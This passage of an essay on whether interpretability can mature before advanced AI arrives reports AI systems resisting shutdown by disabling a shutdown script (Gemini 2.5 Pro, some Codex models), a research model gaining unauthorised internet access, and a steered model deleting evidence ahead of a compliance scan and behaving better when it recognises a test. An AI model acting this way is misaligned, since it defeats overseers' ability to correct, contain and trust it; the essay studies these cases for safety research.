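| Amodei, September 2026 | Agent swarm able to take over the internet | March to September 2027, as a worry | A recent incident and the pace of progress |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By November 2027, if the speed-up compounds | Naive extrapolation |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers | About 2028 | Personal judgement |
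| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Personal judgement |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Personal judgement |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | Survey |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | Survey |

Amodei and the survey panel could both be right. An AI that can hijack the internet in 2027 might still be a worse lawyer or architect than a strong professional for two more decades. This can't reconcile Patel with the panel. Patel's milestone, matching the best experts in every field, is at least as hard as the panel's, beating a 90th-percentile professional, yet Patel's date is 17 to 20 years earlier. The survey's age may explain some of the gap, because the panel answered before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the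 summer and the autumn's advances in mathematics. But Erdil had seen those advances and still gave a median ten years later than Patel's date.

These differences can decide whether interpretability looks worthwhile. Suppose interpretability becomes reliable in October 2032, the middle of the range Amodei gave in 2025, and the deadline is the arrival of AI that matches the best AI researchers. Suppose also that the wait for that AI, starting now, follows an exponential distribution with each forecast as its median. Interpretability then has a 13% chance of being in time under Patel's forecast of two years, 74% under Erdil's forecast of 2040, and 84% under the expert panel's forecast of 2050. The 74% is probably too high, because the exponential distribution puts only about 10% of the probability before 2029, half of what Erdil gives to an intelligence explosion alone.

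The later medians for full automation don't make the danger Amodei describes less urgent. If a swarm could do catastrophic damage in 2027, a method that becomes reliable in 2032 would be five years late, even if full automation takes until 2050. It could still help against later swarms if the first left people able to respond.

### From gaining a lead to slowing down

Policy can change these dates as well as research can. In 2025 Amodei wanted to gain time through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. The controls would slow Chinese companies but not American ones, perhaps giving democracies a lead of one or two years. They could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. For example, a country with a two-year lead could delay for six months and still be 18 months ahead.

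The plan depends on the leading country being able to use its lead to slow down. A company that is two years ahead of China but two months ahead of a domestic competitor can't delay for six months without falling behind that competitor. Export controls don't slow domestic competitors, so the companies would have to slow down together, and in 2025 Amodei doubted that they could.

According to The Decoder, in June 2026 Amodei still framed cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. In his September essay he went further and argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He cited the acceleration since the summer and the Hugging Face incident. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

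The proposal has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic countries coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows. Only the second and third steps would slow AI progress, but the first makes a slowdown credible because each company can learn from outsiders whether the others are keeping to it.

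Under pacing, unlike a pause, training continues, but companies take long enough over each model to align and safeguard it, and outsiders confirm that they have. In November, Amodei again rejected stopping development as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

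The November essay developed the idea into an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. By then Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September, had encouraged similar steps. In December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The teams and auditors may make development safer, but these commitments don't limit its speed.

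### What an extra year would buy

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models show many of the behaviours that worry researchers, and Amodei thinks they offer almost endless material for study. An extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment.

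This is a good argument for interpretability in particular, because researchers need models that show the behavior they want to study. Those who want to know how a model represents a plan to deceive its developer learn more from a model that sometimes makes such plans. They would probably learn more from a year with today's models than from a year with the models of 2023, even with the same methods.

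How much a delay improves the chance of being ready in time depends on the forecast. Suppose again that interpretability becomes reliable in October 2032, and that policy postpones the deadline by two years. The chance of being ready in time then rises from 13% to 26% under Patel's forecast, and from 74% to 82% under Erdil's. The gain is larger under Patel's forecast, which has the earlier deadline, but interpretability would still probably be late.

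A slower pace may not produce a two-year delay. If the deadline is nine months away at the present speed, halving the speed of progress gives only nine extra months. Companies would have to cut the speed to 43% of its present level to gain a year, and to 27% to gain two. With a deadline two years away, halving the speed would gain two years. A slowdown that starts early can therefore be much gentler than one that starts late, and if Amodei's own worry about 2027 is right, it would have to be severe.

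Interpretability would also gain less than the full delay if slower AI progress held back its own research.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the second pause and what followed.

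The second pause did almost nothing to move the deadline for the whole industry. It lasted 11 days, and at METR's latest rate, the time horizon of the best models grows by about 7% in 11 days. OpenAI also paused alone, so its competitors could keep working.

The 11-day pause had lasting effects on how OpenAI contains its models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It has begun to write safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. These changes make another pause easier to carry out, and a company that can halt a run in seconds has more use for a warning from an interpretability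 tool. But 11 days, though enough to repair a known security fault, is far too short to work out how a model thinks. Researchers could use such a pause for interpretability only if they already had a method ready to run.

In this incident, OpenAI stopped because something had visibly gone wrong. Amodei wants companies to slow down before a more capable system causes a catastrophe, which is harder because they would have to resist commercial pressure while the danger is still a forecast.

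### Who decides, and whether rivals follow

Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, regards that kind of agreement as part of the problem, because it leaves the industry regulating itself. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when the essay appeared. Karpf thinks that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

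Karpf's sharpest criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Voluntary evaluators don't have that power behind them. If AI companies or their investors pay them well, they depend on the people they are checking. If they earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf thinks the likelier precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

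METR's work at Anthropic gives this criticism some support. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment and redacted most of the key evidence, explaining that the details could speed up other developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, which is more than the public would otherwise have had, but outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic's explanation may be sincere, which makes the problem worse, because the evidence needed to check whether a company is keeping to a limit on its pace of development may also help rivals develop faster.

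The November essay answers part of the objection by proposing laws. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes two of the essay's positions, that federal law should generally leave states free to go further and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz is much less convinced by the strategy behind the essay. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that its safety practices influence other companies, but Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. If those practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are, the strategy brings the deadline closer without making companies safe enough in time.

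China is the hardest test of whether rivals would comply. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination on safety without loosening export controls, and in September the White House took a small step by setting up an incident-reporting hotline with China. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and supports three bills that Amodei backs to restrain China (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). But coordination and export controls conflict. Controls preserve the lead that lets American companies slow down safely, but China has less reason to limit its own development if the controls will stay in place whatever it does. The United States could use part of its lead for a modest slowdown without China's agreement, but a long slowdown would require an agreement that somebody would have to verify.

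Even if every company complied, a slower pace would not require them to spend the extra time on interpretability. Amodei's 2025 plan set aside part of the lead for interpretability, but the 2026 essays call for progress on alignment more broadly, so it would have to compete with better training, monitoring and security for the same researchers and chips. A company could also spend the slowdown designing its next model, then train it as soon as the limits were lifted, which would undo much of the delay. Embedded evaluators could report how a company divides its computing power between safety research and new capabilities, which would at least show whether it was using the extra time as Amodei hopes.

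## How fast interpretability is progressing

Interpretability has no equivalent of METR's time horizon, a number that researchers can measure in much the same way every few months and extrapolate. Anyone who wants to know how much an extra year would help has to estimate the field's speed from partial measures, such as the number of features found, the size of the circuits that explain a behaviour, and the largest network that anyone fully understands. Some of these have improved a great deal since 2022, but others are still at or near zero.

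### Counting features

Anthropic found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, about 3% of the billion or more concepts that Amodei thinks even a small model may hold. Getting from 3% to 100% would take only about five doublings, but the billion is a guess, and later doublings are probably harder than earlier ones. An autoencoder sees common concepts far more often in training than rare ones, which could easily include a plan to deceive the developer. Amodei also expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and by April 2025 researchers had found only a small number, by hand.

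The feature count leaves out the sparse autoencoder's approximation error, the part of the activations that its features fail to rebuild:

activations = (strength of feature 1 × its direction) + (strength of feature 2 × its direction) + … + error

In the earlier three-neuron example, the Texas direction was (2, 0, −1). Suppose the real activations are (2.1, 0.3, −1) and the autoencoder switches on only the Texas feature. The error is (0.1, 0.3, 0), and its squared length is just under 2% of the activations' squared length. Allowing more features to switch on at once would shrink the error but make the result harder to read.

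Small errors in reconstructing a model's activations can make its predictions much worse. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features had missed something GPT-4's predictions depended on, and nobody could identify it.

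Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported another disappointing result in March 2025, this time on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. Ordinary probes, which read all the activations, were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to the single best sparse-autoencoder feature did much worse, and one that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Researchers had hoped the feature-based probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a feature that really represents harmful intent should carry over to new situations.

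A sparse autoencoder might still find a problem that nobody has thought of, which an ordinary probe can't do because it needs labelled examples. But when researchers already know what they are looking for, having millions of features may not help them find it, so the feature count is a poor guide to progress on safety. DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results, some months before its wider turn to pragmatic work.

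### Smaller circuits

Circuit size looks much more encouraging. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. The researchers did not try to explain the layers that process information between the heads.

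By 2025, OpenAI's interpretability team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao, a member of the team, thinks a day's work is often enough to understand such a circuit fully (*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*). To check a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the behaviour survives. The 2022 work took its averages from sentences of the same type, which can contain information about the task. OpenAI used a slightly stricter test, taking its averages from the whole range of training text.

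On these figures, circuits shrank about 250-fold in three years, but the two results come from different kinds of model. The earlier circuit was in GPT-2. For the later result, OpenAI trained new models in which most of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) offers a fairer comparison, between these sparse models and ordinary dense ones that predict text about equally well. On the same tasks, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Removing a sparse circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for doing the tasks well.

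Sparse models have continued to yield results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But companies deploy dense models, and Gao accepts that circuit sparsity can't itself scale to frontier models. Even in sparse models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

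Gao sees two ways to get from these models to the ones people use. Researchers can train "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of a dense one, which might explain a small part of the dense model's behaviour. They might also find patterns in small models that recur in larger ones. Gao's next milestone is an interpretable GPT-1, which would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, so if researchers reached this milestone today, the models they fully understood would still be at least eight years behind the most capable ones.

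### Networks with a few hundred parameters

*AlgZoo* (January 2026) makes full understanding look even further away. It is a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. The ones ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

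ARC has an unusually precise standard for explaining a network. Researchers should be able to deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples, and the deduction should come at least as close to the true accuracy as random testing would with the same amount of computing. This standard is demanding because random testing works well with little computing. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random tests give a typical error of only 0.2 percentage points.

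| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Yes | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No | 99%, with more neurons |

ARC succeeded in the smallest case, where the network takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its decision depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where a₀ and a₁ take different values in each of six regions. In four regions, the values guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. ARC calculated from this that the network should fail about once in 13,000 cases, which is very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to be as precise.

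Checking every region this way quickly becomes impossible because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for features instead. It worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons do (one tracks the largest number so far), but most of the other 11 are too densely connected to separate. ARC then used the same idea to build a better network by hand, but this did not reveal how the trained network does the task.

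ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate for this network matched random testing. In May, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reported beating random testing on much wider networks, but their weights were still random, so the networks had learned nothing for researchers to explain. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's vice-president of research, Hilton (2026), still described the tiny trained networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

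A model with a trillion parameters is about 35 doublings larger than the 32-parameter network. If the size of the largest fully understood network doubled every 3.6 months, as fast as METR's time horizon has recently grown, reaching a trillion parameters would take ten and a half years. Nothing suggests it is growing that fast. Progress may not be steady, though, because ARC wants an automatic method that would work on networks of any size. If ARC finds one, the size of the largest understood network will increase suddenly.

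### The Jacobian lens

Partial methods for large models have advanced faster. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced a tool that lists the words a model has in mind but has not written. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls it the Jacobian lens. At a chosen layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations would change the model's final activations, both at the current word and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J, and then read the activations h as follows:

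lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the result, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every word, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The averaging picks out what the activations tend to make the model say in general, regardless of what it is about to say now.

In one test, Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The copied sentence gave no sign of the calculation, but the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. In another test, the model silently chose a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

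The part of the activations that researchers can read accounts for at most 10% of their variation, and 6 to 7% for a typical concept. Swapping only that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. With the readable part suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. A scheme that requires several steps of reasoning might therefore have to pass through the readable part.

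The lens has revealed concepts relevant to safety. During alignment tests, it showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that were missing from the model's output. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model recognised a test, and suppressing those concepts could bring out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These are successes, but they don't show how often the lens misses such concepts. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word), and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers.

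The lens is mixed evidence of how fast interpretability is progressing. It refines the logit lens, a 2020 method that works the same way but leaves out J. Anthropic's researchers found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, somewhat less reliably, so part of what they saw could have been found years earlier. But the lens has improved quickly since July. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a version that discards the noisiest data before averaging. In their preliminary tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

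### Why the target recedes

Researchers are trying to understand models that keep changing. Anthropic did most of the Jacobian lens work on Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, about nine months before the paper. Larger models are more complicated, so researchers can find more features every year without understanding a larger share of the newest model. If the number of features they can find and the number in the best model both double each year, coverage that starts at 3% stays at 3%.

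Models now also do far more in a single run. The Dallas circuit explains how a model chose one word, but an agent on a week-long task may write hundreds of thousands of words. Circuit tracing worked well on only about a quarter of prompts. If a decision depended on five steps, each with those same odds and independent of the others, researchers could explain all five about once in a thousand attempts. They rarely need to explain every step, but they need to know which steps mattered.

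Tool use moves part of the process outside the model. An agent may save a note, search the web, hand a subtask to another agent and return to the note hours later. Its activations when it acts show how it read the note, but not why it wrote it. But people can read the files and messages, so in this respect agents are easier to follow than a model that does everything in its activations.

Reasoning that a model never writes down leaves no text for researchers to read. When Anthropic asked models of different sizes to hold a concept in mind while copying unrelated text, larger models generally did so more often. If that trend continues, future models will be able to do more of their reasoning silently, and researchers will have to use activations to recover reasoning that they can now read in the model's output. The Jacobian lens is a response to this problem, and it has to improve at least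 as fast as models' ability to reason silently.

### What the slow returns mean

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks these disappointments were entirely foreseeable. He left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because of such doubts, and partly blames the field's long dominance on a culture of genius worship. The sparse-autoencoder results support scepticism about that popular method, but they are weaker evidence about later methods, such as the Jacobian lens.

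As late as August 2025, even a supporter of interpretability could not name a clear safety success. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), a Stanford researcher, praises how fast the field is advancing technically but finds that gains in safety had come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. Earlier that year, an update had made ChatGPT flatter users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no interpretability tool flagged the problem. Potts still favours a serious long-term investment in interpretability, arguing that behavioural tests will eventually fail as the stakes rise.

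Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in a May 2025 reply to Amodei's essay that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is on course to give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. High reliability here might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Superposition and the errors in the best tools prevent very confident conclusions even if the model isn't deceptive. Nanda also thinks it implausible in general that anyone could be so sure of a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. If that is right, a highly reliable scan may never arrive, and a later deadline would not help. Nanda allowed that major breakthroughs, perhaps by AIs doing research, could change this, and still expected interpretability to improve a portfolio of imperfect safeguards.

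Gao replies to such pessimism that researchers can measure progress and still have plenty of room to improve. A strict test of features would have someone write an explanation of when each feature activates, predict the activations from the explanations alone, and substitute the predictions for the real activations in the model. If the explanations were complete, the model would work as well as before. A strict test of circuits makes similar substitutions to check that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to move gradually to stronger ones.

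A score of zero can't show how fast methods are improving, because a method that is close to working scores the same as a hopeless one. Scores on the weaker tests do change, but researchers have an incentive to choose tests that flatter their results. Gao admits that nobody wants to publish a result that looks no more impressive than the last one just because the test was harder, and wants the field to reward rigour more. Until it does, a run of impressive papers is weak evidence that interpretability is progressing quickly.

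A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is a coherent goal. No person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and even a perfect answer to one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. This is hard in practice because some parts of a model take over when researchers disable others, and some attention heads push against the answer the model eventually gives. Without full understanding, researchers can still aim for answers much more robust than those other methods provide, but the commenter asks why that work would be called ambitious.

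Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, is much more hopeful. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) points out that biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements of living things, while AI researchers can record every number in a network and repeat any experiment. Goodfire also guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. Other areas of AI advanced within a few years once they grew, so interpretability might too. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but a field that small could grow several times over. Extra staff would help less with finding new ideas, though, and both the strict tests and AlgZoo suggest that the field lacks ideas it needs.

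In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. ARC's plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand. Training now finds far more complex behaviour automatically, and ARC hopes a similar automatic search could find the explanations. The executive director gives this less than a 50% chance.

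A one-in-ten chance of success can still justify the work, because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Counting some smaller benefits as well, ARC's executive director expects its next few years of work to cut that risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the work is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, which is sooner than most other ambitious programmes would.

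### Anthropic's 2027 goal

Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If that means the start of the year, less than a month remains. Checking whether the goal has been met would require testing interpretability on a broad set of known problems and measuring the share it finds, and Anthropic has not published such a figure. The Jacobian lens's successes don't provide one, because nobody knows how many problems it missed.

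Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a more modest commitment from February 2026 to make interpretability part of its alignment assessments by 1 October, and to aim for useful evidence beyond what behavioural tests provide. The company had high confidence in the other parts of the assessments but only moderate confidence in this one. It warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. Even a method that works can miss its deadline if the analysis takes too long.

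On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal that contained this commitment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than planned. At least one developer now uses interpretability routinely, which was not true in early 2025, but interpretability is still a long way from reliably detecting most problems.

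Another goal on the same page had a measurable result. Anthropic wanted an automated system to match outside experts at breaking its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Across 24 combinations of question and safeguard, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied it in the other. Researchers could test interpretability in a similar way by hiding faults in a few dozen models and counting how many more faults investigators found with access to the models' internals than without it.

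On 19 October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) listed dated goals for security, automated investigation of attacks, internal monitoring and two policy proposals, but none for interpretability. Anthropic redacts parts of the public version, so it may have a private target, and it says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. Anthropic also considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those that build AI. It expects to be auditing its models' alignment systematically by then, but it has withdrawn the goal that specified what interpretability would contribute to those audits.

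## Partial results that pay off before full understanding

One response to the deadline is to aim for results that will be ready sooner. If the deadline is again three years away on average, a method that takes exactly six months has an 85% chance of being ready in time, one that takes 18 months has a 61% chance, and one that takes seven and a half years has an 8% chance. With these odds, a tool that takes 18 months is worth slightly more than full understanding that takes seven and a half years, even if the tool prevents only a seventh as much harm.

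Two leading teams have reorganised their research around the hope that partial tools prevent that much harm. Google DeepMind's team explained its change in December 2025, and Anthropic's followed a year later.

### How DeepMind's team picks a project

The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well for humanity. Nobody can experiment on AGI yet, so a project begins with what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would leave people better prepared for AGI. Someone worried about AI scheming against its developer might choose the ability to identify hidden goals in powerful future models.

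The researchers then look for a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. For hidden goals, one group can train a model to pursue a secret aim, and another group that doesn't know the aim can try to discover it. Smith and colleagues suggest checking whether success on the proxy would convince the researchers that they were closer to their goal. Much of the team's own work in 2024 failed this check. The team judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, and found designs that reduced the error. But nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would make possible. The team learned far more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where the features performed worse than ordinary probes.

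Once they have a task, researchers try the simplest methods first. They vary the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, train a probe or steer the model, and build something more elaborate only if these fail. The team did this when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was working through a series of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning showed that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

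The team stopped there, without using white-box methods, which read a model's internals. Black-box methods, which use only inputs, outputs and written reasoning, had been enough for Gemini, although the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's team accepts that much of this work isn't mechanistic interpretability and considers the label unimportant. But the distinction matters to a funder deciding what interpretability is worth, because black-box researchers could have produced some of these early results anyway.

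Researchers may also explore without a proxy task, but only for a fixed period. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a line of research is promising, and advises extending the period no more than once. The researchers then look for a task that shows their insight is real, and move on if they can't find one. The evidence has to make sense outside interpretability, so showing that steering with some direction makes a model commit blackmail more often counts for more than claiming that the direction "represents" evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

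### What the approach assumes

Besides prioritizing AGI, the team wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It would keep that horizon even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and researchers progress faster with regular feedback. It also considers AGI likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it places extra value on work that pays off in that window. It considers these short-timeline scenarios the most important to influence and among the easiest to study, since today's models resemble the systems that would matter.

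Either assumption about time alone supports part of the approach, so the approach doesn't depend on a confident forecast of early AGI. Giving extra weight to early scenarios is more debatable. Forethought's estimates favoured later scenarios except for people who can start useful work immediately, a group that includes experienced interpretability researchers at an AI company.

The approach also depends on today's models showing behaviour worth studying, which Amodei thinks they do. Researchers have become better at training deliberately flawed models in which they know the right answer, so short projects can be more productive now than in 2022, whatever the deadline.

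### From 0% to 8%

DeepMind's leading example comes from its competitor Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 artificial scenarios that offered a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, more than 80% of the time the model's output included a comment that it seemed to be facing a test. The scenarios were also very similar to some that Anthropic had used in training.

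A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. Counting misconduct only in answers that don't mention testing would miss any cases where the model recognised the test without saying so. To look for this unspoken recognition, Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an earlier snapshot of the model with the final version. On tests for misconduct, the features that had strengthened most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text.

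The researchers then collected 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features. The other four came from pairs of short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other gives a direction:

v = activations(fictional) − activations(real)

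The researchers steered the model away from this direction at every token:

new activations = old activations − c × v

Here c sets the steering strength. If c is too small, the steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

Steering with any of the 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing much less often. Some directions also produced misconduct, with the highest rates at 8 to 9% of scenarios, though most stayed at zero or between 1 and 5%. In one scenario, a compliance scan was about to expose the model's misconduct, and a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without a record. The model normally refused to delete the files, but with steering it did its routine work and then deleted them. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that evaluation awareness can affect behaviour without appearing in the model's text.

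The effect varied a great deal from one set of tests to another.

| Test | Answers mentioning a test, without steering | Misconduct without steering | Most misconduct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

### What the steering proved

The experiment gives good evidence that evaluation awareness caused some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Steering might have caused misconduct simply by disturbing the model, so the researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the suspected ones. The random features produced no misconduct. In a separate check without steering, the researchers analysed 1,000 answers from an earlier snapshot of the model. Even among answers that did not mention testing, the strength of the suspected features predicted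 misconduct slightly better than chance.

The 8% is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to maximise visible effects, so it does not measure how often the model would misbehave in real use. Eight cases of misconduct in 100 scenarios are also compatible with an underlying rate of about 4 to 15%. The directions might have mixed evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing the awareness also weakened the ethical behaviour, or steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. The random features are a weaker control for the four directions made from pairs of texts, because the researchers set the strengths of those directions separately.

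DeepMind's post claims more than this evidence supports. It concludes that the tests "weren't measuring alignment" but evaluation awareness, and that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic found no sign that the model tried to fool its evaluators, and suggested that noticing a test might remind it of its ethical principles. Even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4 on the tempting scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 did far better on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. An outside review, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also concluded that evaluation awareness was probably not the main cause of the improvement, because the model improved even when it could not tell a test from real use.

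The alignment assessment in the system card also did not report that the steering results had delayed or changed the release. It concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released, and recommended white-box audits as a standard part of testing before release. The episode therefore does not reach the payoff date. It was still useful, because if steering had raised misconduct to 60%, Anthropic would have had a reason to hold the model back that the original score of zero did not reveal.

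Black-box methods also helped. The model's own comments had first revealed the problem. In a different set of tests, Anthropic had another model reject unrealistic messages before Sonnet 4.5 saw them, which cut evaluation awareness by about 25% and raised misconduct by about 5%. Steering let researchers also test how recognizing an evaluation affected the model's behavior when the model had not mentioned it. This took very little understanding of the mechanism, which the researchers said they did not yet know. DeepMind's team was struck that the best method used a direction from a single pair of texts, despite years of work on sparse autoencoders. In longer conversations, though, the sparse autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content was among the most effective directions.

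### Anthropic's new priorities

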